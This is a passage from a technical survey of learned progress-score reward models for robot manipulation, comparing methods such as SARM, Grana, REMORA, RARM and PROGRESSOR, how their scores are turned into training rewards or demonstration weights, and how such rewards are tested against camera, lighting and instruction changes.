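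| Stack cups and put them in a basket | 2 of 10 (6–51%) | 5 of 10 (24–76%) |
| Build an arch from blocks | 1 of 10 (2–40%) | 4 of 10 (17–69%) |
| All four | 10 of 40 (14–40%) | 23 of 40 (42–72%) |

The intervals overlap on every task, so the test can't establish which method is better at any one of them, such as storing an object. The combined difference is more convincing, but it applies only to these four tasks in one workspace with fixed cameras. The test also compares complete methods, so factors other than the new training on order could have caused the difference.

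Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the zero targets can penalise good behaviour. If a demonstration places a plate, then a fork, then a cup, the reordered copy might place the cup before the fork. That sets the table just as well, but its targets are 0 from the cup onwards. The zero targets can also penalise recoveries. A robot that closes the drawer too early, reopens it and stores the object has completed the task, but in the reordered training videos the score never rises again after the first misplaced segment.

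### Training on real mistakes

Recordings of real mistakes can supply what reordered and reversed demonstrations leave out. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 recordings of a two-armed robot, totaling about 15.7 hours of video. In 1,953 recordings, the robot turns parcels so that the label faces up and pushes them away. In the other 1,203, it picks up medicine bottles, shows their codes to a camera and stores the bottles. Annotators marked the task stages and the exact frames of errors such as empty grasps and drops.

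Only 263 recordings contain a mistake, 18 with parcels and 245 with bottles. Most of the bottle mistakes come from sessions in which a policy ran the robot and a person stepped in to correct it. Every recording ends in success, so the dataset includes recoveries from mistakes but no failed attempts.

The targets rise evenly through each stage, fall during an error and then rise again. Suppose a stage covers progress from 0.4 to 0.6 and lasts 100 frames. After 50 frames, the target is 0.5. If an error then lasts 20 frames, the target falls as fast as it had been rising, to 0.46. It then has 30 frames to reach 0.6, so it rises more than twice as fast as it did before the error. With this method, nobody has to estimate how much progress a mistake undid, but the size of the drop depends on how long the error lasted. The target drops less when a bottle falls quickly than when it slips slowly,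 even if it ends up in the same place.

The REMORA model keeps eight memory slots for each camera and updates them with every frame. It gives a probability to each of 201 progress values, which helps when an image fits two stages. If the probabilities peak at progress values of 0.3 and 0.7, the average of 0.5 may match neither stage, so REMORA chooses the peak closest to its previous score. The score can still fall if the robot makes a mistake, but choosing the closest peak could also make a wrong score persist.

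Wang and colleagues trained SARM, the stage-based model for folding shirts, on the same targets and compared the two on new recordings:

| Measure | REMORA | SARM |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, parcels | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Average error, bottles | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| Rank correlation with targets, parcels | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Rank correlation with targets, bottles | 0.959 | 0.978 |

REMORA's scores were also much smoother. But on bottles, where mistakes are common, its error was only slightly lower, and SARM ordered the moments better. We can learn little about mistakes from these averages, because error frames make up about 3% of the annotated bottle frames and less than 0.1% of the parcel frames.

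Choosing the nearest peak mattered most on bottles, where using the median of the probabilities instead raised the error from 0.033 to 0.060. On parcels, the same change made almost no difference. The evidence for the memory is weaker. The researchers compared it with fixed sets of recent images only on parcels, where just one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake. The error was 0.0110 with the memory and 0.0114 with four images spread over the last three seconds. The researchers didn't train a policy with either model's scores.

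### Losing the current subtask but not the finished ones

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, take a different view of how much a mistake should lower the score. Their example is a robot assembling a model airplane in nine subtasks. It has finished six and is inserting a screw when the screw slips. The robot has lost its progress on the screw, but the wing it attached earlier is still in place.

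Grana's reward model receives a written list of the subtasks. It first selects the one that is unfinished, then estimates from 0 to 1 how much of it is done. If k subtasks come before it, p is the estimate and K is the total number, the progress score is

P = (k + p)/K

Halfway through inserting the screw, the score is 6.5/9, or 0.72. When the screw slips, p falls to 0 and the score falls to 6/9, or 0.67. In the recorded example, the robot then picks up a drill and brings it to the empty screw hole. The score stays at 6/9 for the 19 seconds until the robot begins to recover the screw, then rises to 7/9 when the screw is in.

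To create such targets, annotators mark the subtask boundaries and any intervals in which the robot works clumsily or loses progress. Within an attempt at a subtask, progress rises 20 times as fast during normal work as during clumsy work. Marking these intervals and boundaries took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for assigning numerical scores directly. Reviewers also accepted more of the results without changes.

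Cao and colleagues trained the model on 200 mostly short tasks, then adapted it to five assembly tasks with 15 labelled attempts each. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on new attempts, measured in subtasks. SARM, SARM2 and Robometer received the same number of labelled attempts, while GPT-6 used the subtask list without adaptation.

| Task | Subtasks (up to) | Grana | SARM | SARM2 | Robometer | GPT-6 |
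|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Fire truck | 9 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Airplane | 9 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Red car | 10 | 0.39 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Pupgo car | 18 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 1.81 |

The airplane and red car take three to five minutes to assemble, much longer than the tasks most general reward models have been applied to. The true values in the test follow Grana's own rules for mistakes, which may favour Grana slightly. GPT-6 came second on three tasks, but it took about 42 seconds per score, while Grana took 0.16 seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

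The scores also helped policies learn. For the airplane and the red car, the researchers trained policies to copy recorded actions and gave more weight to actions that increased the score. Each figure comes from 12 test attempts:

| Training data | Task | Ordinary copying | Weighted by Grana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and corrected attempts | Airplane | 42% | 58% |
| Demonstrations and corrected attempts | Red car | 42% | 58% |
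| Demonstrations and new successful attempts | Airplane | 50% | 75% |
| Demonstrations and new successful attempts | Red car | 42% | 67% |

Grana did better in all four rows, with 31 successes in 48 attempts compared with 21. No single row is strong evidence, because a difference of 16 points is only two attempts out of 12. In the last two rows, every new attempt had succeeded, so a terminal reward couldn't have separated the good parts of those attempts from the bad parts.

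In these experiments, the model scored recordings after the robot had finished, and it could use later frames to score each moment. The experiments therefore don't show how well Grana would work as a live reward. A smaller version did score live video while the robot assembled a toy tractor, and it determined when the robot should pause to plan and which predicted outcome to pursue. The robot completed nine of ten assemblies this way, compared with two of ten without planning.

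### What the methods assume about order

RoboLongR, REMORA and Grana all need some idea of the right order, but they get it from different places:

| Method | Source of the order | Another valid order | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLongR | The order of segments in each demonstration | May get targets of 0 | Targets in reordered videos stay at 0 |
| REMORA | A fixed list of stages, which can omit stages already done | Absent from the dataset | The target falls gradually, then rises to the end of the stage |
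| Grana | A list that the user supplies | Needs a different list | The current subtask returns to 0, and earlier ones keep their credit |

Grana is the most flexible of the three, because a user can change the list without retraining the model. But the user still has to choose one order for setting a table. If the list starts with the plate and the robot starts with the fork, the robot should earn nothing for the fork until the plate is in place. Grana also counts a finished subtask as finished from then on, so if the wing comes loose while the robot is inserting the screw, the score still includes credit for the wing.

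Recovery can also require steps that aren't on any list. In a simulated example from *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a bowl blocks the robot's path to a wine bottle, so the robot has to move the bowl first. Moving the bowl isn't part of the normal task, so a score tied to the normal order of steps may not rise when the robot does it.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed order by comparing moments within the same attempt. When a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the frames between the drop and the recovery should score lower than those before and after. Annotators mark these moments without scoring them. If the score is 0.6 before the drop and 0.5 after the recovery, and the required margin is 0.1, training lowers any score above 0.4 in between. Ordinary time labels from smooth, successful attempts set the overall scale. In one test without these labels, scores varied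 by only 0.002 within an attempt, far too little for a useful reward.

After 30 minutes of practice on three real insertion tasks, policies trained with these scores and a success signal succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.8% with Robometer's scores and 23.3% with the success signal alone. The model still makes many mistakes about lost progress. In a simulated test on failed attempts, a version of it got only 54% of the comparisons right, up from 42% with time labels alone. The model also receives only the first image, a short recent history and sometimes a picture of the goal. If the robot closed the drawer some time ago, those images may not show whether the cup ever went in.

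## Turning a progress score into training

To train a robot with a progress score, the designer has to turn the score into a reward or use it to choose training data. Depending on how the designer does this, a robot can learn from the same score either to finish a task or to stop just short of finishing.

### Paying the score or paying its change

Suppose an attempt ends when the robot finishes the task or after 100 steps, with no discounting. One robot reaches a score of 0.9 on its first step and waits there until time runs out. Another finishes in 20 steps, with its score rising evenly from 0.05 to 1. If the reward at each step is the score itself, the first robot receives a total of 90 and the second receives 10.5. Training would teach the robot to hover just short of the goal, as the badly weighted drawer formula did.

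If the reward is the change in score since the previous step, waiting collects 0.9 and finishing collects 1. The order is now right, but the margin is only 0.1, so an error of that size in the last score could reverse it. A completion bonus widens the margin, and a cost per step makes waiting expensive:

| Reward | Waits at 0.9 for 100 steps | Finishes in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The score at every step | 90 | 10.5 |
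| The change in score | 0.9 | 1 |
| The change, plus 5 for finishing | 0.9 | 6 |
| The change, plus 5 for finishing, minus 0.01 per step | −0.1 | 5.8 |

A completion bonus must be given only once. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, gives a reward of 5 on the first step that the new bulb is in its socket. The bulb then stays there, so a bonus at every step would reward the robot for standing on the ladder until time ran out. The per-step penalty can also teach the robot to give up, unless failure carries a large penalty, as it does in RECAP.

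Using the score itself as the reward is less harmful when attempts continue after success. If the second robot finished in 20 steps and then stayed at a score of 1 for the other 80, it would collect 90.5, slightly more than the robot that waits at 0.9.

Discounting brings part of the problem back, even when the reward is the change in score. Tan and colleagues call this a "semantic trap" in their paper on Robo-Dopamine. With a discount factor γ and a starting score of zero, the discounted changes over a very long attempt add up to

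(1 − γ) × (s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores. This is the return from paying the score itself, scaled down. Take γ = 0.99 and a robot that can either rush to 0.9 in 10 steps and stay there, or work carefully and finish in 40. Rushing and waiting has a return of 0.86, and finishing has a return of 0.83.

The remedy is to reward each step with γ times the new score minus the old one, as the shaping theorem requires, and to add a reward for success. Each step spent waiting at a score of 0.9 then gets a reward of −0.009. If the score also counts as zero once the attempt ends, the progress rewards cancel over the whole attempt. With a success reward of 1, finishing in 40 steps gives a return of 0.68, while waiting gives zero. Tan and colleagues use this form, as do Nie and colleagues in Event2Reward, the model trained on drops and recoveries.

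### What errors in the score do

Suppose the model scores a scene 0.2 too high whenever the gripper hides the cup. If the reward is the score, a robot that keeps the cup hidden for 50 steps collects an extra 10. If the reward is the change in score from one step to the next, the robot gains 0.2 when the cup disappears and loses 0.2 when it reappears, so it keeps the extra 0.2 only if the attempt ends with the cup still hidden.

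Random errors are a bigger problem when the reward is the change in score. In a 500-step task, the average true change is 0.002 per step. If each score has an independent random error of about 0.02, the difference between consecutive scores has an error of about 0.028, or 14 times the average true change. These errors largely cancel over an attempt, but the learning algorithm assigns credit step by step. Comparing scores 25 steps apart raises the average true change to 0.05 and leaves the error the same size.

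Errors that are always in the same direction don't average out. Nie and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that scores rise with time. If the robot drops a cup and the score keeps rising, the robot is rewarded for the action that lost the progress.

They measured the effect on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. All the policies started from the same pretrained policy and had the same amount of practice. The table gives average success over five runs:

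| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| With Robo-Dopamine's score | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| With Robometer's score | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| With Event2Reward's score | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Adding Robometer's score helped on two groups of tasks but lowered success on the Goal tasks by ten points, a larger drop than the variation between runs would suggest. A dense reward can therefore be worse than none, and a designer can't predict when it will be from how well it works on other tasks. Event2Reward's score helped on all four groups. On three real manipulation tasks, robots trained with it reached 90.0% success after 30 minutes, 23.3 points more than with the success signal alone. In a separate plug-insertion test, the robot reached ten successes in a row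 after 15 minutes with the score and about 45 minutes without it, but each setup was run only once.

### Weighting demonstrations by the progress that follows

A designer can avoid much of this risk by not training the robot to maximise the score. In reward-aligned behaviour cloning, which Chen, Yu and colleagues introduced together with SARM, the reward model scores recorded demonstrations before the policy trains on them. The policy still learns by copying, but the useful parts of the demonstrations get more weight. RECAP uses its advantages for a similar purpose, but it keeps the bad actions and labels them as bad.

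The method cuts each demonstration into pieces of 25 actions, a little under a second. For each piece, r is the score at the end minus the score at the start. The weight w is then:

- 1 if r is above a threshold κ, which Chen, Yu and colleagues set at 0.01;
- (r − μ + 2σ) / 4σ, limited to the range from 0 to 1, if r is between 0 and κ;
- 0 if r is negative.

Here μ and σ are the running average and standard deviation of r over the training data, and μ can't go below zero. Training minimises the weighted average of the pieces' copying errors. A demonstration that gained 0.01 in every piece would finish in 100 pieces, or 83 seconds. Only about 5% of the demonstrations were that fast.

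As an example, let μ and σ both be 0.004:

| Piece of a demonstration | r | Weight | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pull flattens a sleeve | 0.012 | 1 | 57% |
| A slow but correct fold | 0.004 | 0.5 | 29% |
| The operator pauses | 0 | 0.25 | 14% |
| A folded corner slips open | −0.020 | 0 | 0% |

The pause keeps some weight because the rule compares it with the typical piece, which makes little progress in this data. The rule therefore removes setbacks completely but only reduces the influence of pauses.

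Chen, Yu and colleagues tested the method on 200 hours of shirt-folding demonstrations of mixed quality. They fine-tuned π0, an earlier policy from Physical Intelligence, in four ways. One version copied everything, and another copied only the 20 hours of demonstrations that took under two minutes. The other two used all 200 hours, weighted by the scores of either SARM or ReWiND. Each policy had 12 test attempts per task, four with each of three shirts:

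| Training | Shirt starts flat | Shirt starts crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, all demonstrations | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0 of 12 |
| Plain cloning, fast demonstrations only | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0 of 12 |
| Weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

The improvement over plain cloning, from 1 success in 24 attempts to 18, is too large to plausibly be chance. Keeping only fast demonstrations helped with flat shirts but not with crumpled ones. That filter probably discards many recordings of shirts that were hard to flatten, which a robot needs in order to learn flattening. Weighting can keep the good pulls from a slow recording and drop the bad ones.

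ReWiND was the worse reward model, and training with its scores also produced a worse policy. The robot succeeded in 9 of 24 attempts, half as many as with SARM's scores. Chance could explain the gap on either task alone but is less likely to explain the combined results. Each row comes from only one trained policy, though, so a second training run might change the size of the difference.

The SARM paper also tests its model as a reward for reinforcement learning. A simulated arm first learned by behavior cloning from 300 demonstrations to pick up a cube and lift it into a marked region. It then trained for another 10,000 steps, either with more cloning or with SARM's rewards. The paper reports that the rewards improved the policy, but gives the results only as curves. The task has only two stages, so it provides little evidence about folding shirts.

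### Practising in rounds with SARM2

Weighting can't teach the robot anything that the demonstrations don't contain. Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore used SARM2 in a loop called SPIRAL, in which the robot practises and the policy trains between rounds:

1. The policy learns from demonstrations by plain cloning.
2. SARM2 adapts to about 100 labelled attempts by this weak policy.
3. Meanwhile, the policy improves through reinforcement learning on the demonstrations alone, with rewards from the original SARM2.
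4. The robot makes 50 to 100 attempts with the improved policy, the adapted SARM2 scores the recordings, and the policy trains on them. This step repeats two or three times.

The large policy doesn't change during reinforcement learning. A small network learns corrections to the policy's actions, with a penalty on large corrections. At run time, the robot generates four candidate actions and carries out the one with the highest predicted value.

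The value networks learn from two rewards. SARM2's reward for each step trains them by temporal-difference learning, so a good pull on the cloth gets credit before the outcome is known. They also learn, with half as much weight, to predict the discounted terminal reward, which is higher for faster successes. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9995 and 30 steps a second, a success is worth 0.41 at the start of a one-minute attempt and 0.17 at the start of a two-minute one.

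Chen, Zheng and colleagues compared the rewards on folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard. All the policies in the last three rows started from the one trained on demonstrations with both rewards:

| Training | Shorts, flat | Shorts, crumpled | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Demonstrations only* | | | |
| Plain cloning | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 20 |
| Cloning weighted by SARM2 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
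| Reinforcement learning, terminal reward | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning, SARM2's reward | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 9 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning, both rewards | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| *After three rounds* | | | |
| Terminal reward | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Robometer's reward | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| SARM2's reward | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

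When trained on demonstrations alone, weighted cloning and the full reinforcement learning method each succeeded in 21 of 44 attempts. Three rounds of practice with SARM2's reward raised the total to 38. Robometer's reward raised it only to 28, although Robometer had trained on the same labelled attempts as SARM2.

With the terminal reward, the total was 20, so practice brought no overall gain. Successes on crumpled shorts fell from four in 12 attempts to two. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of finding the decisive action in a flattening stage of about three minutes, but a drop that small could also be chance. RECAP took several hundred attempts per task to improve on laundry using success labels, so the terminal reward may have needed more data.

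SPIRAL still needs a person to reset the scene and watch for accidents. Its small corrections can improve a grasp or a pull, but they can't fix a policy that has the wrong plan.

### Withholding reward when the match is doubtful

In live reinforcement learning, the robot practises to maximise the learned reward, so it can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. *RARM* reduces this risk by giving a reward only when it finds a clear match to a successful demonstration.

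Its comparison network learns from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, without any robot data. It receives two five-frame clips and outputs a number for how well they match. Training raises this number for clips from the same part of a video and lowers it for clips from elsewhere and for clips played backwards.

For a new task, someone supplies one successful demonstration. The system divides it into overlapping clips and gives each a progress value based on when it occurs in the demonstration. During practice, the system finds the clip that best matches the robot's last few frames. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the match is strong enough and the clip's progress value is higher than any the robot has reached so far. Otherwise it receives 0.

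Each demonstration clip has its own threshold for a strong match, because clips of distinctive movements score higher. The system sets the threshold by comparing the demonstration with itself, taking each clip's best score and subtracting 0.5. If the clip at progress 0.6 has a best score of 4.0, its threshold is 3.5. A robot that has reached 0.5 then earns a reward of 1 for a match of 3.7 with that clip, and its progress rises to 0.6, but a match of 3.2 earns no reward and leaves its progress at 0.5.

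Under this rule, the robot earns nothing for waiting or repeating a stage. However, it keeps its reward if it ruins earlier work, so the progress reward doesn't directly discourage dropping the shirt. In simulation, the reward also included 5 for success and a penalty of 0.5 per step.

They tested the reward on a real two-armed robot with a fixed π0 policy. A small network learned to choose the random noise from which π0 generates its actions. The table gives successes in 30 tests after 90 practice attempts:

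| Task | Before practice | Terminal reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick an eraser from a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand an object to the other arm | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt in three stages | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the handover task, Robometer's reward again did worse than a plain success signal. RARM's lead was largest on the shirt-folding task, where full successes were rare but partial folds could still earn reward. After 30 attempts, RARM and Robometer had 4 successes each, but after 60 RARM had 12.

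The direct evidence for the gate is thinner. In a comparison of one successful and one failed attempt at folding, the failed attempt's total reward was half that of the successful one when the gate was used, and 1.89 times as large when it wasn't. In simulation, removing the gate made learning worse on both tasks tested. Making it too strict did too, because the robot then hardly ever received any reward.

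The robot can deviate somewhat from the demonstration. In simulation, the success rate fell from 95.6% to 78.9% when the researchers displaced the arm by 10 cm during an attempt, and to 48.2% at 20 cm. But a robot that folds the shirt in a different way may match no part of the demonstration and so receive no reward.

Robo-Dopamine has an optional check that needs no matching threshold. Its model estimates progress once from the starting image and once from the goal image, and the two estimates tend to disagree on unfamiliar scenes. If d is their difference divided by their average, the system multiplies each score update by exp(−αd²), where α sets how strict the check is. With α = 3, estimates of 0.52 and 0.48 leave 98% of the update, while estimates of 0.75 and 0.25 leave 5%. Tan and colleagues report that their full method took policies from near zero to 95% success in about 150 attempts,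 or one hour, but this result doesn't isolate the check's effect.

### Lowering scores on the robot's own images

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, keep changing the reward model while the robot practises. The model receives the starting image, the current image and a goal image. It predicts a bell curve over progress, with a mean μ and a spread σ, and the reward is

r = μ − 0.4 × H

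where H is the entropy of the curve, a measure of its uncertainty. If σ rises from 0.05 to 0.2, H rises by 1.39 and the reward falls by 0.55, more than half of the whole progress scale. The robot therefore earns much less in scenes where the model is unsure.

A model can also give confident but wrong scores to images that appear in no demonstration. Ayalew and colleagues counter this with a step they call push-back, which trains the model to score images from the robot's own attempts at 0.9 times their current score. A score of 0.8 would fall to 0.72 after one full correction and 0.28 after ten. The model also keeps training on the demonstrations with their normal labels, which keeps scores up for images like those in the demonstrations.

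They tested the method on six simulated tabletop tasks, with 100 demonstrations for each task and no success signal. It reached higher returns than five other methods in opening a drawer and hammering a nail, with a tenth of the practice. It also learned to open a door and insert a peg, where almost all the other methods failed. Push-back helped most with opening the door and hammering the nail.

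In the simplest task, reaching for a point, the policy performed best after a tenth of the training and then got worse. The decline was smaller without push-back. The researchers suspect that the robot's behaviour had become so similar to the demonstrations that push-back was penalising correct actions. VICE, which labels all the policy's images as failures, has the same weakness. It might help to stop push-back once the robot often succeeds, and the researchers suggest varying its strength.

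PROGRESSOR uses the score itself as the reward, so it also gives the robot an incentive to delay finishing when success ends the attempt. Its tests on a real arm didn't involve live practice, so push-back has only been tried in simulation. The real-arm tests instead used the scores to weight 40 demonstrations per task, half of them failures. The resulting policies did better on average than those trained with VIP's or GVL's scores as weights.

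### Choosing between weighting, practice and a mixture

The choice depends largely on how much the designer trusts the score. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 reward models and other evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough for selecting and filtering data. But scores within an attempt tracked how far along the attempt was more closely than the actual state of the task. They conclude that the harder a policy optimises against a reward, the more accurate that reward needs to be.

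This favours weighting when the score is new or only roughly right. An error in the score makes the policy copy a poor action from a demonstration, but it can't lead the robot to search for other actions that the score wrongly rewards. Weighting also needs no practice time or resets. It helps most when the designer has many demonstrations of uneven quality, as with the 200 hours of shirt folding. If all the demonstrations are good, weighting has little to filter out, and the policy stays close to what people showed it.

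Practice is worthwhile when the demonstrations have stopped helping and someone is available to reset the scene. Ninety shirt-folding attempts of up to 50 seconds took RARM's robot at most 75 minutes, not counting resets. A SPIRAL round of 100 attempts at crumpled shorts can take almost seven hours at four minutes each. Training in rounds lets people watch the recordings and correct the scores before the policy trains on them. Live learning leaves no time for this, so it needs a more reliable score, a safeguard such as RARM's gate, or both.

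Adding a terminal reward takes little extra work during practice, since the person who resets the scene can record whether the attempt succeeded. In SPIRAL's training on demonstrations, using both rewards gave 21 successes in 44 attempts, compared with 18 for SARM2's reward alone and 12 for the terminal reward alone. The difference between 21 and 18 is small, but there is also a theoretical reason to include the terminal reward. If only the discounted change in the progress score is added to it, the terminal reward alone determines which policy is best, so a bad score can slow learning without changing the best policy.

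That protection depends on the robot sometimes succeeding. RARM's robot folded the shirt in 2 of 30 attempts before practice. At that rate, 90 attempts would produce about six successes. Until successes become more common, the policy learns almost entirely from the progress score.

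## Checking a learned reward before and during training

An error in a progress score may not show up until the robot has practised against it for hours. It is easier to look for errors using recorded video, because the robot doesn't have to move and the same recordings can test several reward models. But the results are easy to misread. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues warn that different tests measure different properties, so a good result on one is weak evidence of good results on the others.

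### Tests on recorded video, and a clock that passes some of them

Researchers commonly measure a learned reward's average error against progress labels and check whether it correctly orders the frames in successful demonstrations and ranks several attempts at the same task. They can also keep the video but change the written task, which should lower the score.

A reward model could ignore the images and simply report the fraction of the recording that has passed. In a 100-frame demonstration, its scores would be 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The scores rise with every frame, so the frame-order correlation is exactly 1. They also lie on a straight line, so *Robometer*'s stricter version of the measure is 1 too. Both measures would be 1 for every successful demonstration of every task.

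| Test | Result for the clock |
|---|---|
| Frame order in successful demonstrations | 1 (perfect) |
| Error against time labels | 0 (perfect) |
| Ranking of good and bad attempts | 0 (no better than chance), because every attempt ends with a score of 1 |
| Change of instruction | The score stays the same |
| Frame order when a demonstration plays backwards | −1 (every pair in the wrong order) |

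Playing videos backwards is a simple way to detect a reward model whose scores rise with elapsed time regardless of what the robot does. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried this on real recordings of three cup-handling tasks in *AnyviewMeter*, a method for adapting reward models to particular cameras. On reversed clips, the original Robometer's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 to 0.53 with the correct order. Versions trained further on the same tasks, partly with reversed clips, reached 0.85 or more.

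Failed attempts are even more informative. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, built a benchmark of 1,101 attempts at 90 tasks, of which only 40% end in or near success. It includes 259 successful recordings that stop partway through, which catch models that give full marks at the end of any clip. People checked and corrected the progress labels. The table gives the share of frame pairs that each model ordered correctly (counting differences of up to 10 points as ties), how often it put the final state in the right third of the progress scale, and its average error in points out of 100:

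| Model | Order, successes | Order, other attempts | Right final third | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng (27 billion parameters) | 80.9% | 69.4% | 78.7% | 9.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.5% | 66.7% | 80.9% | 12.0 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8 billion) | 69.6% | 61.5% | 73.1% | 21.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 72.9% | 59.0% | 57.3% | 18.5 |
| Robometer | 80.1% | 63.2% | 54.6% | 22.9 |

On successful runs, Robometer does about as well as the two best models. On final states it scores 54.6%, compared with 49.9% for a program that always answers "lowest third" and 40.1% for one that uses only elapsed time. In one recording, the robot lifts a fork and then drops it outside the box, so the true progress falls from 70 to 0. After the drop, Yuheng's score falls to 3, while Robometer's is 71.

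The comparison favours Yuheng and GPT-6 Astra, because both received labelled pictures from a successful demonstration, while Robometer and RoboReward received only the instruction. Yuheng was also trained on labels from the same annotation process as the benchmark's.

Liu and colleagues also trained Yuheng with ordinary time labels. Its average over the benchmark's three agreement measures fell from 73.3% to 62.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 58.5% for the 27-billion-parameter model. With time labels, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, and the researchers think it had learned the elapsed-time shortcut more thoroughly. The training data for the time-label versions also left out failed attempts, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

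### Changing one word of the instruction

*Robometer* tests instructions by scoring every demonstration in a set against every instruction in it. A good model gives high scores only where the two match, and Robometer separated them more clearly than the models it was compared with. But most wrong instructions in such a test describe a quite different task. *CriticHack* tried smaller changes on 3,584 simulated attempts at opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. In some of them, the robot had opened the upper drawer instead. The table gives Robometer's average success probability for the same videos under four instructions:

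| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "open the bottom drawer" | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer clearly distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but it hardly distinguishes one drawer from another. When the instruction names the top drawer, it scores attempts that opened that drawer lower than attempts that opened a different one. RoboReward 8B makes the same mistake, averaging 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one on its five-point scale. An instruction test therefore has to include tasks that could be confused with each other in the robot's own workspace.

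### Changing the camera and the light

In the gear tasks that Du and colleagues studied, a new camera position reduced the performance of three of six image classifiers almost to chance. Learned progress scores hold up better in some tests, but a new viewpoint can still change them a lot.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reward called DiTaR to ignore such changes in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*. They first train a network to predict how the scene will look from the written instruction and a small code computed from the video. Because the instruction already specifies the task, the code mostly needs to capture other visual details. They then freeze the network, remove the instruction and train a second code to supply the missing task information. The reward uses only this second code and rises when the robot's recent movement fits the learned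 course of the task better than before.

One test measured how much a learned reward changed when videos of successful attempts were altered. Ideally, the change would be zero, since the robot does the same thing in both versions. VIPER and Diffusion Reward are older methods that reward behaviour that is likely under a video-prediction model.

| Change | Videos | DiTaR | ReWiND | VIPER | Diffusion Reward |
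|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | Simulated | 24% | 60% | 45% | 43% |
| Camera moved | Real | 4% | 61% | 10% | 32% |
| Camera turned by 8° | Simulated | 28% | 55% | 41% | 45% |
| Camera turned by 8° | Real | 4% | 30% | 16% | 35% |
| Strong change of light | Simulated | 19% | 30% | 50% | 39% |
| Strong change of light | Real | 2% | 10% | 30% | 21% |

Turning the camera by 8°, which someone could easily do by bumping a tripod, changed ReWiND's reward by 30% on real video. DiTaR did best in every row. But it had trained on large collections of varied robot videos, while the other three had trained on expert videos of the test tasks, so the data may account for part of its lead. These percentages also don't show whether a reward would still work. If every score drops by 30%, the best attempt still has the highest score, but a fixed threshold for success may stop working.

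Tu and colleagues measured the error directly in four simulated tasks, where the simulator supplies the true progress. They compared the original Robometer with a version trained further on images of each task, taken from a wide range of angles. They then tested both from angles in that range and from cameras well outside it. The figures are average errors on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Original, usual angles | Original, far angles | Adapted, usual angles | Adapted, far angles |
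|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Push a cube | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Stack two cubes | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Insert a peg | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The original model is about equally inaccurate from every angle. Adapting it to the task cuts the error by 47% to 70% at the usual angles, but for pushing and peg insertion, the adapted model's error is about twice as high at the far angles as at the usual ones.

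A second camera helps if the model processes both images together. Doing this with the cameras' positions as an extra input reduced the error at far angles to between 0.03 and 0.05 on all four tasks, though one of the two cameras always stayed in a familiar place. Averaging the scores from two cameras is less reliable. In a test of the original Robometer on the cube-picking task, the best single camera's scores had a correlation of 0.79, and averaging them with the worst camera's scores lowered this to 0.43. Nobody has yet trained a policy with these adapted scores.

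Milder image faults do less harm. In *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Robo-Dopamine's accuracy fell from 83% to 81% when random noise made up 5% of each image, and to 75% at 10%. SARM, the shirt-folding model, also got only slightly worse when the brightness changed.

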